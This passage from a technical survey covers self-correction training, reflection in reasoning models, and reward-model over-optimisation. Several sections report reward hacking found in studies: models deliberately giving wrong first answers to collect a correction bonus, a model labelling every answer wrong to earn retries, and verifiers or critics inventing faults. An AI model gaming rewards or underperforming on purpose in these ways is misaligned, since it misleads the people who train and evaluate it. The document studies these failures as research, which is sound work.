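If α is above 1, the factor in front of r₁ is negative, so a right first attempt lowers the total. With α at 10, two right answers earn 2 points, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11. A model that can solve a problem would earn more by making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it. Even if the correction worked only one time in five, the model would average 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 points, which is still more than 2.

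An appendix to the paper explains why the training doesn't directly encourage deliberate mistakes on the first attempt. Kumar and colleagues adjusted each attempt only according to its own reward, and the bonus counted only towards the second. A deliberate mistake would therefore lose the first attempt its point without earning it the bonus. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, so the results show no sign of deliberate mistakes. The training could still encourage them indirectly, because the same weights produce both attempts and training the second can change the first. The penalty in stage two is probably too weak to prevent that.

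When credit is assigned this way, the bonus only makes the second attempt count 11 times as much as it otherwise would. The reward r₁ is already fixed when the model writes its second attempt, so the term −αr₁ is the same for every possible second attempt and, on average, has no effect on which ones training reinforces. That leaves (1 + α)r₂. Policy A's advantage over policy B in the example above therefore has no effect on training, which may be why removing the bonus hurt performance so little.

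Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first attempt with 80% of later rewards, with α at 1. The model still stopped correcting itself. That run is little evidence about deliberate mistakes, because r₁ was multiplied by 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, which still favours a right first answer. With α at 10, the multiplier would have been −7, which favours a wrong one.

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) rebuilt SCoRe for smaller open models and found little advantage over ordinary two-attempt training. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, accuracy rose from 61.9% on the first attempt to 63.9% on the second with SCoRe, and from 62.1% to 64.0% with ordinary training. With Qwen2.5-7B, final accuracy averaged 37.4% over four sets of problems with SCoRe and 36.9% with ordinary training. The model changed fewer of its answers after ordinary training, as Kumar and colleagues had found, but its final answers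 were about as accurate. The rebuilt version may have needed different settings, since the original code was not public.

### Deliberate mistakes in practice

A model can learn to give a wrong first answer and then correct it when the reward for the correction also credits the first answer. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, trained a model that answers questions about images. The model wrote both answers in one response, separated by a marker, and received a single reward for the whole response. The reward was 1 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones, and −0.25 for a right answer followed by a wrong one.

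After about 200 training steps, the model began to insert mistakes that it could then correct. In one case it reasoned correctly, gave a wrong answer anyway, and then made a trivial correction. An extra quarter of a point was enough to cause this. Training became unstable, and the model's reasoning got worse overall. A plain reward for the final answer avoided the exploit, but accuracy was almost the same before and after the marker, so the model did not learn to correct itself this way either.

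Ding and colleagues solved this by initially excluding the first answer from the update, while a penalty kept it close to what the original model would produce. Later they trained on first answers too, but only in responses where both answers were right or both were wrong, so that a wrong answer could never gain credit from the correction that followed it.

The researchers also had few examples of successful corrections to train on. Adding "Wait" to the answers of a related reasoning model corrected only 0.3% of them. To get more examples, the researchers took eight responses to a question, each containing a first and a second answer, and paired every first answer with every second answer. From the resulting 64 pairs, they chose a balanced set of good and bad corrections. The trained model averaged 71.7 on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.7 for ordinary reinforcement learning with as many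 training examples per question. The one-point gain may not come entirely from self-correction, because the model was first fine-tuned on corrections written by a larger model that had access to the right answers.

The same credit problem affects agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026), the model writes a reflection that locates the step where a failed attempt went wrong, then retries from that step. The method rewards the reflection according to how well the retry goes. It doesn't apply the reward for a successful retry to the failed steps, because that would reinforce the original mistakes.

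### Rewarding the check or the analysis

Other methods reward the text between the two answers. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve a problem, check the solution, and try again if it failed the check. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 3,100 examples with up to four attempts each. The failed attempts came from the model itself, and harder problems got longer examples. The fine-tuning trained the model to write the checks and the final solution, but not the wrong solutions.

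Ma and colleagues then used two forms of reinforcement learning. One based the reward only on the last solution. The other rewarded every correct solution and every check that agreed with the answer key. This second form compared each step only with steps that had the same record of earlier successes and failures. For example, it did not compare a second attempt that followed a failed first attempt with first attempts.

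Fine-tuning raised accuracy on MATH from 51.0% to 81.6%, and reinforcement learning on final solutions raised it to 84.4%. These figures measure the accuracy of the final answer, not the change between attempts, so the gain from fine-tuning doesn't necessarily contradict the poor results of imitation in the SCoRe experiments. Much of that gain probably came from learning to write long solutions, because fine-tuning on the same number of long solutions from another reasoning model, with no special format for checking, raised accuracy to 80.2%. Llama-3.1-8B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 1.6 points from the fine-tuning and another 5.4 from reinforcement learning.

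Ma and colleagues report that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-Math-7B correct more of its wrong answers and change fewer right answers to wrong ones. It is unclear how much this added to the model's accuracy. Another group trained the same starting model with ordinary reinforcement learning and reached 82.4%, about two points below Ma and colleagues' result, but used different training data.

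*PAG* uses a similar check but rewards it separately, and the model revises only if the check finds the answer wrong. When Jiang and colleagues let the reward for a second attempt count towards the check before it, the model began to call every answer wrong, because doing so always gave it another chance to earn a reward. They solved the problem as Kumar and colleagues had, by judging each part of the response only on its own result.

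*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) used an outside check to notify the model when it failed. The model then wrote a short reflection on what went wrong and tried again. If the retry succeeded, training rewarded only the words of the reflection. In one task, Countdown, the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The share of Qwen2.5-7B's failures on this task that a retry fixed rose from about 9% to 15% after training.

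First attempts improved as well, although the training never rewarded them. Qwen2.5-1.5B's first-try score on Countdown rose from 6.0% to 34.9%. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflection improves reasoning in general. Because the model started at only 6%, it may also have learned simpler things, such as remembering to use every number exactly once.

*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined this idea with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model practised on problems that it solved between a third and two thirds of the time, and the software saved its wrong answers. After every five rounds of training, the model received some of these answers, was told that they were wrong, and had to write an analysis and a corrected solution. If the new solution was right, only the analysis earned the reward. The old mistakes were fixed text in the prompt, so the correction stage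 did not reward the model for making new ones. But the model was given only wrong answers at this stage, so it did not practise deciding whether an answer needed correcting.

ScRPO's tests measured single answers with no revision. On five sets of mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 58.8% to 64.8%, and one with 7 billion improved from 74.6% to 77.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone reached 62.5% and 76.4%. Most of the larger model's advantage over ordinary training came from a filter that selected problems of medium difficulty. Without the filter, it scored 76.6%, 0.2 points above ordinary training.

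The larger model's success at correcting its saved errors rose from 15.2% to a peak of 31.9% during training. The filter kept only problems that the model solved in at least a third of its attempts, so even at the peak, a fresh attempt would probably have worked more often than a correction. The wrong solution in the prompt may have led the model back to the same mistake.

### Better first answers or better corrections?

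Four of these studies give accuracy before and after revision, which helps show where their gains come from. For the revised answers in the table, Kumar and colleagues had a model take a second look at its answer, while Jiang and colleagues had it revise only after a failed self-check. Bensal and colleagues had a model retry after the software reported a failure. Abbasloo and Cheng measured the answer a model settled on after arguing against its own first answer.

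| Study and model | Test | First answer, before training | First answer, after training | Revised answer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash | MATH | 52.6% | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro | HumanEval | 53.7% | 52.4% | 64.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 53.2% | 62.2% | 65.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | MATH | 28.7% | 35.1% | 36.7% |
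| Bensal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 31.7% | 41.6% | 50.3% |
| Abbasloo and Cheng, Qwen3-8B | Nine benchmarks | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.9% |
| Abbasloo and Cheng, Gemma-2 9B | Nine benchmarks | 27.0% | 36.9% | 37.8% |

In every row except HumanEval, training improved the first answer by more than revision then did. Most of that improvement doesn't require training in self-correction. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on single attempts, its first answers reached 61.6%, almost as high as the 62.2% in the table. Bensal and colleagues' figures also make revision look more effective than it is, because the models retried only known failures.

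Abbasloo and Cheng separated the two sources of improvement more carefully. They gave each model's answers to 17 challengers, which argued against them, and sorted the cases into four kinds according to whether the model and the challenger were right. If π is the share of cases of one kind and r is how often the model ends on the right answer in them, the change in accuracy is the sum over the four kinds of

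(change in π) × (old r) + (new π) × (change in r)

A model can gain from training because its better first answers put it in easier situations, or because it makes better decisions in the same kind of situation. Abbasloo and Cheng reran SCoRe's training on two open models. Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 points from easier situations but lost 1.3 through worse decisions. Gemma-2 9B gained 1.8 points from easier situations and 0.2 from better decisions. With their own method, Self-Disagreement, better decisions added 11.1 points on Qwen3-8B and 14.8 on Gemma-2 9B.

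The comparison puts SCoRe at a disadvantage because SCoRe trains a model to review its answer rather than to resist an argument. The retrained versions also had only 250 and 100 training steps, compared with 3,000 for the original on MATH.

In Self-Disagreement, the model writes an argument against its answer without seeing the answer key, then judges that argument before answering again. Training never rewards the argument, so the model has no incentive to argue badly. Much of what it learns is to keep its original answer. After training, when Qwen3-8B was right and the challenger was wrong, it kept the right answer 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. But when the challenger was right and the model was wrong, it ended on the right answer only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%.

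To test whether training had only made the models more stubborn, Abbasloo and Cheng gave the trained and untrained versions the same first answers and the same challenges. They then averaged how often each version kept right answers and how often it accepted good corrections. A model that only becomes more stubborn keeps more right answers but accepts fewer good corrections. The average rose from 68.7% to 73.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 59.0% to 76.2% for Gemma-2 9B, so both models had become better at telling good challenges from bad ones. Firmly instructing the untrained Qwen3-8B to keep its first answer raised its average only to 70.3%.

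Even so, the trained models found few new right answers by arguing with themselves. On the nine benchmarks, arguing lowered the untrained Qwen3-8B's score by 3.3 points and the untrained Gemma-2 9B's by 7.1. After training, it raised their scores by 0.3 and 0.9 points, so nearly all of the benefit of training came from the models no longer abandoning right answers.

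## Do the reflections of reasoning models correct anything?

Reasoning models check their work within a single response, whereas SCoRe and similar methods train a model to make a separate second attempt. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer, often thousands of words long, with frequent phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Reflection is the part of this text that re-examines an answer the model has already reached.

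### Where "wait" comes from

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to this behaviour in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1. An experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek then trained it with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding responses for their accuracy and format. The responses became longer and more accurate, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in which the model began to reconsider what it had written. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) quotes the example: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment".

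A reward for right final answers can encourage such passages indirectly. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and checks its work in three of them. Two of the three checked solutions are right, but only one of the other five is. The average reward is 3/8, so each right solution gets a push of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375, before any scaling. The pushes on the checked solutions add up to +0.875, so the model becomes more likely to write "let me check". The update reinforces every word of a right solution, including checks that only repeated a correct calculation. Over many problems, useless checks get no net push in either direction unless the trainers penalise length.

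Reinforcement learning can only strengthen phrases that the model already sometimes writes. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of them "wait" still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments). By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models picked up the word when developers fine-tuned them on other models' written reasoning.

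Reflection usually appears before reinforcement learning, which then makes it more common. OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, shows this order. The word was almost absent after the first stage of pretraining, but appeared 4 times per 1,000 tokens after a later stage whose data included reasoning texts. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to about 13 per 1,000. DeepSeek-R1-Zero probably followed a similar path, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found "wait" and even "aha" in the responses of its base model. *SRPO* (2025) reports that reflection was rare early in a training run and later became common, which also fits amplification of an existing habit.

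A model doesn't need the word "wait" to answer accurately. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", and then applied reinforcement learning. The model's use of the word fell from 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens to none in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A model may check its work without using the word, so counts of "wait" are a poor measure of checking.

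### What happens after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured reflection by its effect on the answer. They collected 3,427 responses to problems from five mathematics sets from each of eight reasoning models, which had between 7 billion and 685 billion weights. Another language model read each chain of thought line by line and marked every place where it gave a possible answer. People who checked 426 of these marks judged 94% of them correct. A program then compared each possible answer with the answer key.

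Kang and colleagues treat the text between two successive candidate answers as one reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if a right answer stays right or a wrong answer stays the same, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

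The 90% figure makes the checks look worse than they are. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, even a perfect checker will mostly confirm them, and a model that checks the same right answer five times adds five confirmations to the count. The recovery rate is more informative, and we can estimate it roughly from another of their experiments. They trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and used it to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning there.

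| Test | Full reasoning | Stopped at first answer | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28.4% |
| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% | 29.9% |

On average, 19.1% of the answers were wrong when the reasoning stopped early and 15.3% when it ran to the end, so reflection removed about a fifth of the errors. On MATH-500 it removed more than half, reducing the error rate from 5.6% to 2.6%. The detector may sometimes have mistaken an intermediate value for an answer and stopped the model too soon, which would make these estimates somewhat too high.

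A second small model tried to predict from the question alone whether reflection would help. When it predicted a benefit, the software let the reasoning continue to the third candidate answer. This reduced the average loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

### Why reflective examples still help in training

Models trained on long, reflective solutions do better than models trained on shorter ones, which is surprising if most reflections change nothing. To test this, Kang and colleagues took solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times, cut them after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, and had the original model write a final answer from there. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because reflection makes solutions longer, the set with the most reflection covered 3,405 problems, while the set with the least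 covered 6,754.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on sets of solutions cut at different answers. Models trained on solutions cut at the sixth answer scored 4.05 points higher on average than models trained on solutions cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and better reflection for only 0.3, although the models trained on the longer solutions wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response. Kang and colleagues suggest that first answers improved because repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, but they did not test this directly.

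The solutions in that experiment may have contained too few corrections to learn from. Kang and colleagues therefore built five more training sets from 6,000 problems. Each problem had one solution with a successful correction and one with only confirmations, and the share of solutions with corrections ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets. Changing that share made no clear difference. When the trained models had a wrong candidate answer, their next one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time with every set.

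Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern in two open models. In the 7-billion-weight model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-weight model, it raised them by 4.6 and 0.3 points. This resembles the behaviour collapse in two-attempt training, except that these models still write long checks.

### Checks that repeat the mistake

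Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted the steps of mathematical solutions into 17 kinds, including four kinds of reflection. In most of the reflection, the models looked back over their work for errors. They seldom identified why an attempt had failed or changed their strategy as a result. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after giving an answer, it corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none and made three right answers wrong.

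The models could do better with more specific guidance. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct itself and cut the reasoning after the first wrong answer. They then used instructions and examples to prompt the model to reflect more fully, by finding the cause of the failure, considering alternatives and adjusting its approach. It reached the right answer in 43 cases, or 69%. But the researchers did not test whether the instructions would also lead the models to change right answers to wrong ones, or compare the results with the models simply starting over without the instructions.

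Mathematics problems have one right answer, which makes errors relatively easy to notice. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a more open-ended task. It asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions of a kind psychologists use, in which an obvious answer is wrong. The questions could not copy or closely imitate those in existing tests. Three language models judged the questions. When a question failed, the model that wrote it had to explain the failure, write advice for itself and try again.

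The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% after the retries. Among the retries that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the original, compared with about 75% expected by chance because a few kinds of failure were so common. The ten-point difference suggests that models often repeated a fault they had just described. In one case, o4-mini stated the rule against copying from the existing test, copied a well-known question from it, and chose the same question again on the retry.

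A plain retry with no written reflection worked about as well as two of the three reflection methods, so much of the improvement probably came from having another try. Models marketed for their reasoning gained no more than the others. However, the models were prompted to retry after an outside judge had reported a failure, so these results don't measure the checks that a reasoning model makes unprompted. The judges also agreed only moderately with human raters.

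### Corrections made along the way

Kang and colleagues count a correction only if the model has already written a full candidate answer. If a model makes an arithmetic error in the third line, corrects it in the fourth and then reaches the right answer, they record a right first answer and no correction. Some of the improvement in first answers may therefore come from self-correction before the first answer is complete.

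The evidence on these earlier corrections is mixed. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million chains of thought for changes of approach partway through. These changes were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. But when the researchers triggered a change at moments of high uncertainty, accuracy reliably improved.

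Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, give a more favourable picture. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate which answer DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were leaning towards as they wrote. On easy questions of fact, the probes could often identify the final answer long before it appeared in the text, and stopping early cut the number of tokens by up to 80% at similar accuracy. On hard science questions, the reduction was at most 30%. Backtracking and "aha" moments appeared almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift between answers, so these passages seem to reflect real uncertainty. This is compatible with d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's findings, since a model can be uncertain and still switch to another wrong approach.

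A check can be useful even when it leaves the answer unchanged, because it helps the model decide whether to give that answer. Counting only corrected answers would miss this benefit. *REIN* (2026) trains a model both to reflect and to withhold unreliable answers. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%), a net gain of 60 right answers, or just under two percentage points. In another 262 cases the model gave no substantive answer, and most of these came from wrong or unreliable drafts.

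Newer models may also check themselves better. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, whose solutions had about three times as many steps as DeepSeek-R1's. Self-monitoring made up a larger share of its correct solutions than of its incorrect ones, which was not true of the earlier models. All eight models in *First Try Matters* date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Most of this research uses open models because their full chains of thought are available.

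### Changing the reasoning to test it

Researchers can test whether a passage of reasoning matters by altering or removing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved, introduced an error into one step of each solution, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

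| Model | School arithmetic | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama usually ignored the false step on easy problems and followed it much more often on hard ones. The third model, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, followed the false step far less often on the two harder sets. This suggests that reasoning training makes a model more robust to mistakes in its text. The comparison isn't quite even, because this model's altered steps came from the write-up that follows its main reasoning, and it had already worked out an answer by then.

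A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning model detected the error. Two human annotators reviewed 500 of the continuations and agreed on every case in which the error had led to a wrong answer, but found that the language model that labelled the rest had counted too many self-corrections. In many of these cases, the reasoning model had carried on as if the false step were not there. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly finds that models often give the correct final answer even though the error has corrupted their written reasoning.

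This matters for studies that count self-corrections automatically. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), for example, reports self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of reasoning models' responses, against 3% to 15% for comparison models. But automatic labels can be misleading. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. The estimated share of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the experts' labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% by those of one language-model judge.

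Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors in OLMo-3's solutions to see whether the model would write "wait" after them. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the planted errors and 19.9% of the error-free passages. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become better at distinguishing the two, but false alarms remained common. If one passage in ten contained an error, only about 24% of its uses of "wait" would follow an error, compared with 21% before reinforcement learning.

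Other experiments remove reflections. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, noticed that models tend to give the word "wait" a lower probability when it introduces a needless confirmation than when it introduces other reflections. Blocking the word whenever its probability was low made responses from five models 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, with nearly the same accuracy. This method removes only low-probability reflections, which may be why it reduces accuracy less than stopping at the first answer does.

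*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) builds a similar idea into training. It estimates how much each step matters by making targeted changes to the model's weights. Deleting low-scoring steps preserved accuracy better than deleting the steps other methods selected. During training, the method gives less credit to low-scoring steps in a right solution and protects high-scoring steps from blame. This addresses the weakness of final-answer rewards, which reinforce useful and redundant checks alike.

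### Rewarding effective reflection

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, reward the quality of the reflection itself. Their method has two stages. In the first, Self-Critique Fine-Tuning (SCFT), a model solves problems and then writes critiques of its own solutions. The researchers keep the critiques that end in the right answer, whether they repair a wrong solution or confirm a right one, and fine-tune the model on them. A mixture with two repairs for every confirmation worked best.

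The second stage, Reinforcement Learning with Effective Reflection Rewards (RLERR), adds a score from a strong language model to the usual reward for a right answer. This model reads the whole chain of thought and rates its reflections from 0 to 10. A reflection should be truthful, suggest a way forward, locate the error precisely, involve a real check and add something new. Truthfulness comes first, and a reflection that finds fault with a correct step or approves a wrong one can earn at most 2 points.

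DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy on four tests rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after SCFT and to 65.1% after RLERR. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, without critiques, reached 59.1%. In a smaller model, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at about 49% with both rewards and levelled off at 42% to 44% with either one alone.

These figures show better answers but not necessarily better reflection. Wang and colleagues measure reflection by the effective reflection ratio, the share of all reflection words, such as "wait", that appear in responses with a right answer. The ratio doesn't measure whether a reflection corrected an error, and it can rise even if no reflection changes. If a model writes ten responses with 20 reflection words in each and six are right, the ratio is 0.6. If training makes a seventh response right, the ratio rises to 0.7. The 7B model's ratio on AIME 2024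 rose from 0.26 to 0.50, more than its accuracy gain can explain. The rest of the rise must come from a change in where the words appear. Before training, a wrong response contained on average about 3.6 times as many reflection words as a right one, and afterwards about 1.7 times as many.

Wang and colleagues also tested correction more directly by having the 7B reasoning model review another model's solutions. The other model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had answered seven of the 30 AIME 2024 problems correctly. Before training, the reasoning model corrected one wrong answer and spoiled two right ones. After SCFT it corrected four and spoiled one, and after RLERR it corrected nine and spoiled one, raising the score to 15 out of 30.

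This is a clear improvement, but the reviewer was correcting another model's mistakes. It was also much better at these problems than the model it reviewed. Working from scratch, it solved 55.6% of them before training and 63.1% after RLERR. When it started from the other model's solutions, it scored only 20% before training and 50% after. Training made it much less likely to follow a bad draft, but it would still have done better by solving the problems from scratch.

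## How are learned evaluators trained, and how do they go wrong?

To reward good reflection, developers need a second model that reads the reasoning and scores it. They have to train this evaluator too, and a policy can learn to exploit any mistake the evaluator makes consistently.

### From scores to written criticism

To fit a standard reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, developers adjust its scores r to match the formula

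P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. If A leads by two points, the prediction rises to 88%. The score doesn't show what is wrong with the weaker answer.

Other reward models, which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) calls process reward models, score each step of the reasoning separately. If a 20-step solution first goes wrong at step 6, training can reinforce the first five steps and discourage the sixth, instead of treating all 20 alike. But proofs written by language models often contain minor slips before the mistake that ruins the argument, so an evaluator that stopped at the first error would often penalize a harmless step. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors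 from those that a small correction would fix.

An evaluator can also describe flaws in words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models by imitation to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. People shown the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws, and the criticisms also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead. The researchers found no clear sign that the models' ability to name a flaw caught up with their ability to tell that a summary was flawed as the models grew, so even large models may have detected flaws that they did not describe.

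McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug as a reviewer would, and then rated several critiques of the altered program. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The contractors could check the critiques against the inserted bugs. Without a known bug, a contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is true, and training on unaltered programs produced worse critics.

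Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to other contractors' critiques 63% of the time on programs with naturally occurring errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they made fewer comments and sometimes did not know the relevant software library.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones and more trivial complaints. To control the length, the software compared 28 sampled critiques of each program. It scored each one by adding a bonus for every passage criticised to the reward model's score, and chose the highest total. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real bugs but also invented more. Contractors who edited the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and invented fewer.

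Many newer evaluators reason at length before they give a verdict, which seems to help mainly in larger models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared such evaluators with score-only reward models on seven sets of test questions. The 7-billion-weight version of the paper's own reasoning evaluator did worse than the score-only models of similar size. The 32-billion-weight version had an average accuracy of 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of a score-only model with 70 billion weights.

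### Over-optimisation

Training against a reward model is effectively a search for high-scoring outputs, and some outputs rank well only because the reward model scores them too high. Over-optimisation begins when real quality starts to fall while the reward model's score is still rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with models of the GPT-3 generation. Asking people to judge the outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for the people, and its scores counted as the truth. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the labels, and optimised a policy against the smaller models. In one method, the policy wrote n answers and the software kept the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning.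 In both, the true score rose at first and later fell, following these formulas:

- best of n answers: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The constants α and β depend on the reward model.

When the software picks the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 in the first formula, the true score would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the true score would be a third lower than at its peak, even though the reward model would rate the chosen answer higher. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted their results for up to 60,000.

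The fall in true score must come from something other than simple random error, such as the reward model systematically overrating a type of output. Suppose the measured score were the true score plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with the same spread. Choosing high scorers would then select for luck as much as for quality, so each extra point of measured score would bring, on average, half a point of true score. The true score would rise more slowly than the measured score, but it would never fall.

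Larger reward models and more training data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise any sooner. The usual KL penalty acted like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the original model, the policy's true score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

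Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model, in methods that train the policy directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

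Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Because M appears inside a logarithm, more data raises the limit slowly. When p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 14.5 and the limit by only 38%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence doesn't raise the limit.

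Aouad and colleagues also tested the law with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model of 70 billion weights to supply the true rewards. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The limit explains why gains stop, but not why they reverse. The proof also assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise from compared answers to others, and the mathematical model accounts for this only through p.

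### Training a verifier and a prover together

Proofs are hard to evaluate automatically because an answer key can't be used to check whether an argument is sound. A model rewarded for correct final answers can reach them through bad reasoning, and many problems have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model both to write proofs and to judge them.

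The team collected 17,503 competition problems, mostly ones that ask for a proof, and had an earlier model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. A verifier then learned to write an analysis of a proof that ended in a score. As long as it kept to the required format, its reward was

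1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

A verifier can earn this reward by inventing faults. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it leaves out a case. If a verifier overlooks the missing case, objects to a valid step and gives the proof 0.5, it earns the full reward, so training reinforces the invented objection along with the correct score.

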